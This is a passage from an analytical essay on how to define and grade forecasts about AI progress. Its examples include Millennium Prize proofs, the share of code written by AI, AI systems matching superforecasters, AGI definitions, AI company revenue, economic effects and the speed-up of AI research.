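| AI solves or substantially assists in solving a Millennium Prize Problem | LEAP experts, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| AI solves "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem" | AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | 17 Metaculus users, June 2026 | Median of December 2035 |
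| AI solves the next one | 230 Metaculus users, November 2025 | 38% |

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports two more results from 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Alpöge also released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with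 several checkers.

If the question were only whether AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, it would therefore resolve "yes" in September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

Applying the phrase "substantially assist" requires a judgement about who did what. LEAP would count AI's contribution if five mathematicians in the relevant field agreed that it was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The Riemann proof seems to qualify. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It also reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, so the proof would fail a test that required AI to operate independently. The September proof fits that test better, but Live Science reports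 a dispute over credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

A question about the prize will take years longer to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists the Clay Institute's three conditions: a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. If a qualifying journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of its release, the prize could be awarded in September 2028 at the earliest. The Poincaré conjecture took seven years from publication to recognition, and a similar delay would push the date to 2033.

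The Riemann proof could take even longer. It is 17 million lines of code, and Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages. The two-year period cannot start until a qualifying outlet publishes some version of the proof.

LEAP counts a problem as solved only if the Clay Institute accepts the proof, so its question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve "no", even though AI had produced correct proofs by 2026. The table below compares the Brier scores for three forecasts under each criterion. Dan Mayland is the superforecaster the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed.

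| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Score if a correct proof is enough | Score if the Clay Institute must accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| LEAP's median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off", which is fair if the aim is to forecast AI's mathematical ability. Mayland answered the question as written. He put 2027 "almost to zero" because of the two-year rule, but gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median.

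Other panellists gave low numbers because they thought current AI could not produce the conceptual breakthroughs these problems needed. They were wrong about AI, but they will get the same excellent scores for 2027 as the panellists who had read the rules. Readers can tell the two groups apart from the written reasons that LEAP collects, but not from the scores.

Panellists also interpreted "substantially assist" differently. Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speed-up of human work, while those with low forecasts required a contribution that people could not have made alone. The median of 60% for 2040 therefore combines answers to an easy question and a hard one. Mayland warns that with a poorly defined question "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

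A computer-checked proof is a much better criterion than the prize for measuring what AI can do in mathematics, because it can settle a forecasting question in days. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts must still check that the theorem in the code matches the original conjecture. A question could name the formal statement in advance and ask separately whether a person guided the search.

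### AI writing 90% of code

Amodei made his best-known forecast about programming in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In the council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he predicts that in three to six months AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code." In twelve months, he says, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

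News reports soon changed the wording of his forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported that he predicted 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from his twelve-month forecast. Ten months later, Fortune (2026) reported the 90% forecast as "up to 90%" within six to nine months. That deadline is three months later than the original, and a share of 20% would satisfy "up to 90%".

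The AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast "missed" in its record of 4 September 2026. According to an October report by the news site Infobae, Anthropic said in a securities filing that month that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Whether the filing vindicates Amodei depends first on whose code we count:

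- **One engineer's code.** Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, had reported such claims in January.
- **Anthropic's code.** The share was over 90% in September 2026, a year after Amodei's six months ran out. The company may have passed 90% earlier. Fortune judged in January that the forecast had proved largely true of Anthropic, but its evidence was a single product, Claude Cowork, which Claude had written almost entirely.
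- **Everyone's code.** In January, according to Fortune, AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code in most other businesses.

Amodei's forecast can be read in more than one way. He introduced it with "what we are finding", which suggests experience inside Anthropic, but he was answering a question about jobs across the economy. He said "the code" without naming a company, which most naturally means code in general, and on that reading he was badly wrong. If he meant Anthropic's code, he seems from the available figures to have been right about the direction and too early by somewhere between a few months and a year. Grading the forecast "missed" treats these two errors alike, although they should lead to very different assessments of his judgement.

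Amodei also gave no probability for the forecast about code, saying only "I think". In the same talk he put his confidence at 70% or 80% for a different prediction, that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years. If a grader takes "I think" to mean 75%, a miss scores 0.56, but that score is based on a probability the grader chose.

Even with an agreed denominator, the share of code written by AI does not measure how much human work AI has replaced. According to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote 5% of that code, each engineer would be writing more than 2.25 times as much by hand as they contributed in total in 2024. AI makes code easier to produce, so programmers ask for more of it, including tests and one-off scripts that nobody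 would have written before.

A better question would specify the organisation, the unit (such as lines merged into shared code), whether tests and throwaway scripts count, and the month. It would still only measure who wrote the code, so a forecaster who wants to know whether AI can replace programmers needs a different target.

### Matching superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Its dataset questions come from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Its market questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events.

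On 23 February 2026 the institute published survey results in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) replied that many of those who expected AI to win early also thought it would mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it drew its objections from the institute's full report.

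One objection is that the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench dates from 2024, and AI systems were answering different questions. The organisers adjust the Brier scores for question difficulty to make the two comparable, but the adjustment adds uncertainty. Good Judgment also pointed out that many questions were about weather, sport or finance, where fast access to data helps more than judgement.

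The benchmark tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one could also beat the superforecasters by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

When Good Judgment wrote its reply, superforecasters still led the overall table. On market questions they were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI entrant.

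A comparison that Metaculus ran in early 2026 avoids two of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions over the same period, so nobody had to adjust an old baseline. Metaculus chose the ten bots for its team based on their results on other questions, so no bot could have been selected because of luck on these 99. The professionals' team won by an average of 1.25 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie, since 99 questions are too few to show that the true gap is zero.

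The result changes when individuals are compared instead of teams. Nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot. A forecast that "AI will match professional forecasters by spring 2026" would therefore look nearly right on the team scores but plainly wrong on the individual rankings.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between several AI systems and superforecasters was no longer statistically significant. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which weakens the objection about data-heavy questions. The institute acknowledged that the comparison with a 2024 baseline was becoming less reliable and planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the autumn.

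In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Metaculus also repeated its comparison of teams, using questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, describes as a statistical tie.

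Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI systems had roughly caught up with top human forecasters on short-run questions by the second half of 2026. Both Metaculus comparisons used questions that resolved within months. Good Judgment noted that ForecastBench's longer-range questions were still pending, and AI might do better or worse on those.

Whether the milestone has been reached still depends on the verb used to define it. The Cup result satisfies "an AI wins an open forecasting contest". The July result supports "match", but "beat" remains open because the institute says the result fits parity better than outperformance.

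A sound criterion for a "match" sets a maximum gap in advance, such as two points, and requires the whole interval for the gap to lie within it. The spring result would fail that test because its interval includes a professional lead of 4.87 points. Defining "match" as "no statistically significant difference" would be a mistake, because that test gets easier to pass as the number of questions falls. With 99 questions, Metaculus's interval extended 3.6 points on either side of the estimate. With about 25, it would extend roughly twice as far, and a seven-point lead for the professionals would count as a match.

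### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Forecasters cannot use that description to decide whether a forecast came true, so they have written their own definitions, which differ in what AI must do and how well.

| Source | What AI must do | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
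| Metaculus, easier question | Pass the SAT (a US college admissions test), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices | Late 2020s or early 2030s, as of 2022 |
| Metaculus, harder question | Answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set, pass a Turing test and explain its choices | Late 2020s or early 2030s, as of 2022 |
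| AI Futures Project, "superhuman coder" | Do the best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027, in its scenario *AI 2027* |
| State of AI Report | Not stated | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, treats a superhuman coder as one of several stages in its forecasts, not as AGI. A later stage, closer to what most people mean by AGI, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. People sometimes compare the project's date for the coder with other groups' dates for AGI, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Todd notes that *AI 2027* also describes the outcome its writers considered most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast.

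A system could satisfy some of these definitions and fail others. One that did every office job very well would still fail Metaculus's harder question if it could not control a robot well enough to build the Lego set. LEAP's definition excludes physical work but limits cost, so the same system would fail it if it cost six times as much as a person.

Definitions with several conditions resolve late, because every condition must hold. If condition i is first met at time tᵢ, the whole definition is met at

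T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

Suppose AI has a 90% chance of meeting LEAP's standard by 2040 in each of ten occupations. If these outcomes were independent, the chance of meeting it in all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Progress in one occupation usually goes with progress in others, so the true figure would be higher, but could not exceed 90%. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single difficult one could delay AGI, as LEAP defines it, by years.

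LEAP's date is also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year if that happened. The median expert gave 80%, and the median year was 2050. If we treat these as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Experts put the conditional probability at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057, some seven years later than the date in a headline of "AGI by 2050".

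A footnote in the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top human is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but a system could outperform people on "the vast majority" of all tasks and still fall short in whole occupations. A panellist's verdict in 2040 could depend on which definition they remembered.

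It is hard to tell from the table how much of the spread in dates comes from the definitions, because the forecasters and the years in which they answered also differ. Alexander describes a cleaner comparison from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which defined human-level AI in two ways. The median date was 2061 when the definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 when it required them to do this for every occupation.

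Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet it was 77 years later. The gap can't reflect a real difference between the two events. Respondents seem to have had no settled view and to have formed one from the wording of the question. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, expected only one to five years between an AI that met the two AGI definitions and one that could beat humans at everything.

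Forecasters can also change their definitions when they update a forecast. In 2020 Cotra estimated a median date of 2052 for "transformative AI", meaning AI that can do everything as well as humans. Two years later she moved it to 2040. According to Alexander, one of her four reasons was that she had adopted a less demanding definition. To measure how far her view of AI had changed, one would need to subtract the part of the 12-year shift that came from the new definition.

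The last row of the table is the hardest to grade. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts from an annual review of the field. Most describe an observable event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It leaves unspecified what AGI means, who will decide whether it has been reached, and whether the deadline is the start or the end of the year. The report's editors graded the previous set before the US elections of November 2026. If they keep to that schedule, they will grade "AGI 2027" before 2027 ends.

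The editors can mark unclear cases "partial". They did so for a forecast that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery, because researchers did not broadly agree on how significant the reported discoveries were. They did the same for an early forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate, commenting that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". A grader using LEAP's definition would need to check every office occupation before marking "AGI 2027" a hit, while one who required only a superhuman coder could mark it a hit much sooner.

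## Revenue, jobs and economic output as targets

Companies and statistical offices publish figures on revenue, employment and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) for their own reasons. Forecasters can use these figures as targets without defining AGI. They are closer than benchmark scores to what most people want to know about AI, but many things besides AI affect them.

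### From capability to GDP

AI affects the economy in several steps. A model first has to be able to do a task, and then somebody has to adopt it and pay for it. If the work then takes fewer hours, productivity rises, and the employer can cut staff or take on more work. GDP rises only if the economy as a whole produces more.

| Step | Possible target | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | METR's time horizon | Choice of test tasks |
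| Adoption | Share of work tasks done with AI | Price, regulation, staff training |
| Revenue | AI companies' annualised revenue | Price, competition, accounting rules |
| Productivity | Output per hour worked | Reorganisation of work, recessions |
| Employment | Jobs in occupations exposed to AI | Demand for the product, interest rates, outsourcing |
| GDP | Annual growth | Consumer spending, investment, population |

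Each step also takes time. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, according to Todd. That was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, but people still did nearly all their work without AI, including many tasks it could already do.

Suppose an accounting firm has sales of $10 million a year. It spends $1 million on AI, lets go of staff who together earned $2 million, and serves the same clients at the same fees. The AI company's revenue rises by $1 million, and so does the firm's profit. The firm's output per hour goes up and its employment goes down. GDP doesn't change, because the firm and the AI company together produce the same $10 million of accounting as before. GDP will rise when the former staff produce something elsewhere, or when the firm takes on more clients.

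A forecaster who predicted that AI would replace these accountants would therefore look right on revenue, productivity and employment, but might look wrong on GDP.

### The case for and against revenue

Revenue is a useful target because customers rarely keep paying for a tool that doesn't help them, so a model that does well on tests but badly at work will earn little. Revenue also has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a benchmark does. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026.

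Revenue can be a misleading measure of how much work AI does because it also depends on price. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy ten times as many tasks, revenue stays the same although AI does ten times the work. Competition is pushing prices down. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reports that customers were turning to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to save money, which led OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models. A customer who switches to DeepSeek may use as much AI as before, but the switch would appear as a decline in a forecast question based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

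Sales can also exaggerate how useful AI is. An AI company can sell below cost while investors cover the loss, and its customers may be start-ups spending investors' money. Anthropic's accounts suggest that selling below cost made little difference to its revenue in the first half of 2026. The company filed to go public in October, and a news report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, gives an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion for that period, which means it spent about $1.04 for every dollar of sales. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment tied to its rising valuation. The accounts don't show how much of the customers' money came from investors.

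Revenue can also grow while capability stands still. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, sales would almost certainly keep rising for a while as more people adopted them. At other times, revenue jumps when a model becomes just good enough for a new product. OpenAI made $28 million in 2022, when its GPT-3 model was a niche product. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the next quarter.

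A forecaster could predict capability well and still miss a jump in revenue. If companies began to keep their best models for internal use, revenue would instead understate what AI could do.

### Annualised and calendar-year revenue

Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example by multiplying the latest month by 12. Calendar-year revenue is what a company earns from January to December. The two are the same if sales are level, but they can differ by a factor of two if the company is growing fast.

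If annualised revenue grows by a constant percentage each month, from a at the start of the year to b at the end, then

calendar-year revenue = (b − a) / ln(b/a).

If a company's annualised revenue triples from $10 billion to $30 billion over a calendar year, its revenue for that year is about $18 billion. OpenAI's 2025 figures show a similar gap. Its chief financial officer said that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* puts the company's expected revenue for calendar 2025 at $13 billion.

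Reported revenue also depends on accounting rules. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share. If the customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI would record $80. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic's finances, who estimated that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. That would still leave Anthropic about $20 billion ahead of OpenAI on the figures available in September 2026.

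A revenue question should name the companies, the type of revenue, the accounting method and the source. The 2025 survey question, as worded in Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), specified "publicly reported annualized revenues". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published regular accounts at the time, so graders had to rely on press reports, which could be several months old. Anthropic's filing is now a better source for its quarterly and yearly revenue, but not for its monthly revenue.

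### Why forecasters missed 2025 revenue

In its survey, AI Digest also asked respondents to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The organisers gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that revenue at the end of December was about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, a total of $6.4 billion.

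Suppose forecasters took the $4.7 billion and multiplied it by the growth they expected. The result was 30.4/16 = 1.90 times the forecast, and we can split that factor in two:

- **Stale baseline:** 6.4/4.7 = 1.36
- **Underestimated growth:** actual growth was 30.4/6.4 = 4.75 times and expected growth was 16/4.7 = 3.40 times, so the error was 4.75/3.40 = 1.40

Multiplying 1.36 by 1.40 gives back the 1.90. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so they let us say what share of the error each part caused:

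ln 1.90 = ln 1.36 + ln 1.40

0.64 = 0.31 + 0.33

On a log scale, the stale baseline accounts for 48% of the error and underestimated growth for 52%. In dollars, the split depends on which is corrected first. Correcting the baseline first raises the forecast from $16 billion to $21.8 billion, so the baseline accounts for 40% of the $14.4 billion error. If the growth rate is corrected first, the baseline accounts for 56%.

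This assumes that forecasters used the figure they were given. A forecaster who already knew that revenue was $6.4 billion and still answered $16 billion was expecting revenue to grow 2.5 times, so the whole error would come from underestimating growth. Epoch AI found that many of the written explanations seemed to assume growth of two to three times a year, which is consistent with both possibilities. Even tripling the correct baseline would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

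Forecasters may have mistakenly predicted calendar-year revenue, which the formula above puts at about $15 billion for 2025, very close to their median. But of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, only two clearly referred to full-year revenue, and 22 were unclear. Anyone who multiplied the survey's starting figure would also have got an annualised answer, whichever kind of revenue they had in mind.

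People were overconfident, and their forecasts were too low. Only 57.7% of the 111 valid 80% ranges contained the result. All the ranges were for the same outcome, and many of the people who gave them had seen the same outdated baseline, so they provide much less evidence than ranges for 111 separate questions would.

Graders should measure errors in revenue forecasts as ratios, because scoring in dollars favours people who guess low. The median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, an error of $14.4 billion. A forecast too high by the same factor would have been $57.8 billion, an error of $27.4 billion.

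Forecasts for 2026 have also been too low, even though forecasters had better baselines. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. His own median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high.

### AI 2027's revenue figures

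*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, follows a fictional leading AI company called OpenBrain. The scenario's revenue forecasts have held up well, but people who grade them quote different numbers for 2026: $35 billion, $38 billion, $45 billion and $55 billion.

Two of these are annualised figures for different dates. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives $18 billion for the end of 2025 and $55 billion for 2026. If the second figure is for December, growth at a constant percentage rate would reach $38 billion at the start of September, the figure Todd uses for that month.

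The $45 billion is a calendar-year figure from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. *Compute Forecast* started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. It assumed that growth would slow gradually but stay very fast, because customers would pay well for AI agents that could work as remote employees. It projected revenue of $14 billion for 2025, $45 billion for 2026 and $140 billion for 2027.

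It is less clear what the $35 billion measures. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to MIT Technology Review, Anthropic had nearly reached that figure by October. Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the magazine seems to have treated the $35 billion as calendar-year revenue. If annualised revenue grew steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion over the year, total revenue would be about $33 billion, so the $35 billion may have been calculated from the scenario's annualised figures. If so, *AI 2027* contains two calendar-year forecasts for 2026 that don't agree.

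| Forecast | *AI 2027* | Outcome | Outcome as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | 1.1 |
| Calendar year 2025 | $14 billion | $13 billion (OpenAI's expectation) | 0.9 |
| Annualised, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) | 1.7 |
| Calendar year 2026 | $45 billion | About $50 billion (Anthropic, if the fourth quarter equals the third) | 1.1 |

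For 2025, OpenAI was slightly ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on annualised revenue and slightly behind it on calendar-year revenue. For 2026, Anthropic is ahead of the scenario on both measures. At the scenario's growth rates, it is about six months ahead on annualised revenue but about five weeks ahead on calendar-year revenue.

The calendar-year estimate for 2026 adds a fourth quarter of $17 billion, the same as the third, to the $33.24 billion. That fourth-quarter figure is probably too low for a company whose third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth was slowing. With a flat fourth quarter, OpenAI's accounting method could lower Anthropic's total to about $45 billion, the figure in the supplement. If the forecast is scored on annualised revenue,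 the choice of method does not change the verdict.

Graders must also decide which real company represents OpenBrain. The scenario describes whichever company leads, so switching from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 is fair, but it lets graders pick the company that grew faster each year. OpenAI would also have beaten the September figure. FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $50 billion at the end of September.

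Critics thought these revenue forecasts were far too high. *Comments on “AI 2027”* called $140 billion in 2027 implausible, partly because OpenAI's forecast did not reach $125 billion until 2029. If Anthropic's revenue is $50 billion in 2026, it will need to grow 2.8-fold to reach $140 billion the following year. That growth rate would be extraordinary for a company of its size, but slower than Anthropic's recent growth.

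*AI 2027* predicted both total revenue and its sources. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario, worked out how OpenAI might reach about $100 billion in annualised revenue by mid-2027. In its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025), agents bring in $62.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and consumer subscriptions bring in $14.5 billion. If a company reached the total mainly through consumer subscriptions, the revenue forecast would be right but the prediction about agents would be wrong. You and Bye's view that coding agents drove revenue growth in 2026 suggests that the forecast was right about the source of revenue as well as the amount, though coding is only one of the five kinds of agent work FutureSearch listed.

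### Software output and employment

The effects of AI are smaller and harder to identify further along the chain from capability to economic output. Software is a good place to look for them, because programmers adopted AI early. If AI let programmers write code 2.8 times as fast but software releases rose by only 30%, a forecast that programmers' output would double would be too low for coding speed and much too high for releases.

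Such a gap can arise because writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose it takes a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If s is 2.8 and f is 36%, releases rise by a factor of 1.3. The numbers are invented, but the formula shows how a large gain on one task can produce only a small gain in finished products. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56% unless the other steps also got faster.

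Researchers can look for an effect on employment by comparing jobs that are highly exposed to AI with other jobs. The gap between the two groups can overstate the number of jobs that AI destroyed, because a worker who moves from an exposed job to a less exposed one lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second.

Comparisons of this kind can be written as

estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in other jobs.

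If jobs exposed to AI fall by 20% and other jobs by 5%, the estimated effect of AI is −15 percentage points. The calculation assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. Programming jobs are among the most exposed, and technology companies might have cut them anyway because they had hired too many people or because interest rates rose. Any such cuts would be counted as an effect of AI.

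A forecast's score also depends on which employment measure is used. If firms stop recruiting young people but keep their existing staff, hiring falls well before total headcount does. A forecaster who predicted damage to young people's job prospects would then score well if the target was hiring but badly if it was headcount.

### Productivity and GDP

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that the productivity gains promised from AI have yet to appear, as Newsroom America reports. GDP could still grow quickly, because it includes investment. A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, before anyone knows whether customers will want what it produces. Imported chips add much less, because GDP excludes imports. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology companies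 spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. Fast GDP growth during such a building boom would be weak evidence that AI was useful.

Attributing productivity growth to AI requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose productivity grows by 2% in a year. AI might have added half a percentage point to growth that would otherwise have been 1.5%, or it might have added nothing, and the published figure would be the same. Half a point is a substantial effect, but ordinary economic swings can easily hide it.

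AI is also still small compared with the economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which they put at around a thousandth of the world economy. Even if all of that were extra output, doubling it in a year would barely change world growth. AI that saves a business far more than it costs would have a larger effect, but its revenue would not measure the additional benefit.

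### What "no large effect yet" earns

Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while", and so far he has been right. Newsroom America reports that Pethokoukis draws a stronger conclusion, that forecasts about the models themselves have been good but forecasts about their social and economic effects have been wrong.

A forecaster should get very little credit for predicting no large effect by 2026 if nearly everyone else predicted the same. Suppose the question is whether US output per hour will grow by more than 4% in 2027. A sceptic who thinks AI will never matter much gives this a 1% probability, while someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the early 2030s gives it a 4% probability. If growth stays below 4%, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0016, both excellent.

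The result would also do little to show which of them has the better view of AI. The sceptic gave a 99% chance to what happened and the other forecaster gave it 96%, so the odds in favour of the sceptic's view should rise by a factor of 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03. If the forecasts and the result were the same every year, those odds would take about 22 years to double.

A later date would separate the two forecasters much better, but it would mean a longer wait for the result. If the sceptic gives a 5% chance that productivity growth will exceed 4% in 2035 and the other forecaster gives 60%, growth below 4% in that single year would multiply the odds in the sceptic's favour by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4.

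Forecasters who correctly predict no large effect score better than those who predict a large one. The *AI 2027* scenario had the stock market rising by 30% in 2026, but MIT Technology Review found that this had not happened, according to Newsroom America. A forecaster who had given that rise a low probability would have scored better than one who relied on the scenario.

Revenue could show which of the two views is right long before productivity or GDP does. You and Bye calculate that if the leading companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it implies that either revenue growth slows within six years or AI has a dramatic effect on the economy. Forecasts can therefore be scored each year against whether growth has slowed.

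## The speed-up of AI research as a target

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. Some forecasters care more about how much this speeds up AI research than about revenue or jobs, because it could create a feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models do more research work, which in turn produces better models. If the loop is strong enough, AI progress will keep accelerating, and forecasts that extrapolate past trends in benchmarks or revenue will predict far too little progress.

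The AI Futures Project builds its forecasts around this loop. One stage is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project used to predict its arrival from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would have. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they now prefer to use coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20.

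### Faster coding, faster research and faster progress

A claim that AI has doubled the speed of AI research can mean three different things.

| Meaning | What gets faster | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster coding | Writing, testing and fixing code | Time spent checking the AI's work |
| Faster research | Finding better ways to build and train models | Judgement about what to try, and computing power for experiments |
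| Faster overall progress | The rate at which models become more capable | Computing power for training |

Doubling the speed of coding has a much smaller effect on overall progress. Suppose coding takes 40% of researchers' working time, and AI makes it twice as fast while everything else takes as long as before. By the formula used earlier for software releases, researchers get through their work

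1 / (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 1.25

times as fast. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and faster coding doesn't give them any more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, research speeds up by the square root of the gain in labour:

√1.25 = 1.12.

Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If better methods normally account for half of all progress, research that is 12% faster makes overall progress only 6% faster.

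Suppose AI has doubled the pace of overall progress. In this example, research must have become three times as fast, because the half of progress that comes from computing power hasn't changed. Researchers' labour must then have become nine times as fast. Cotra's ranges are two to three times for research and four to nine times for labour. Even instant coding would make the researchers in the example only 1.67 times as fast, so AI would have to be helping with much more than code.

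### METR's trials with programmers

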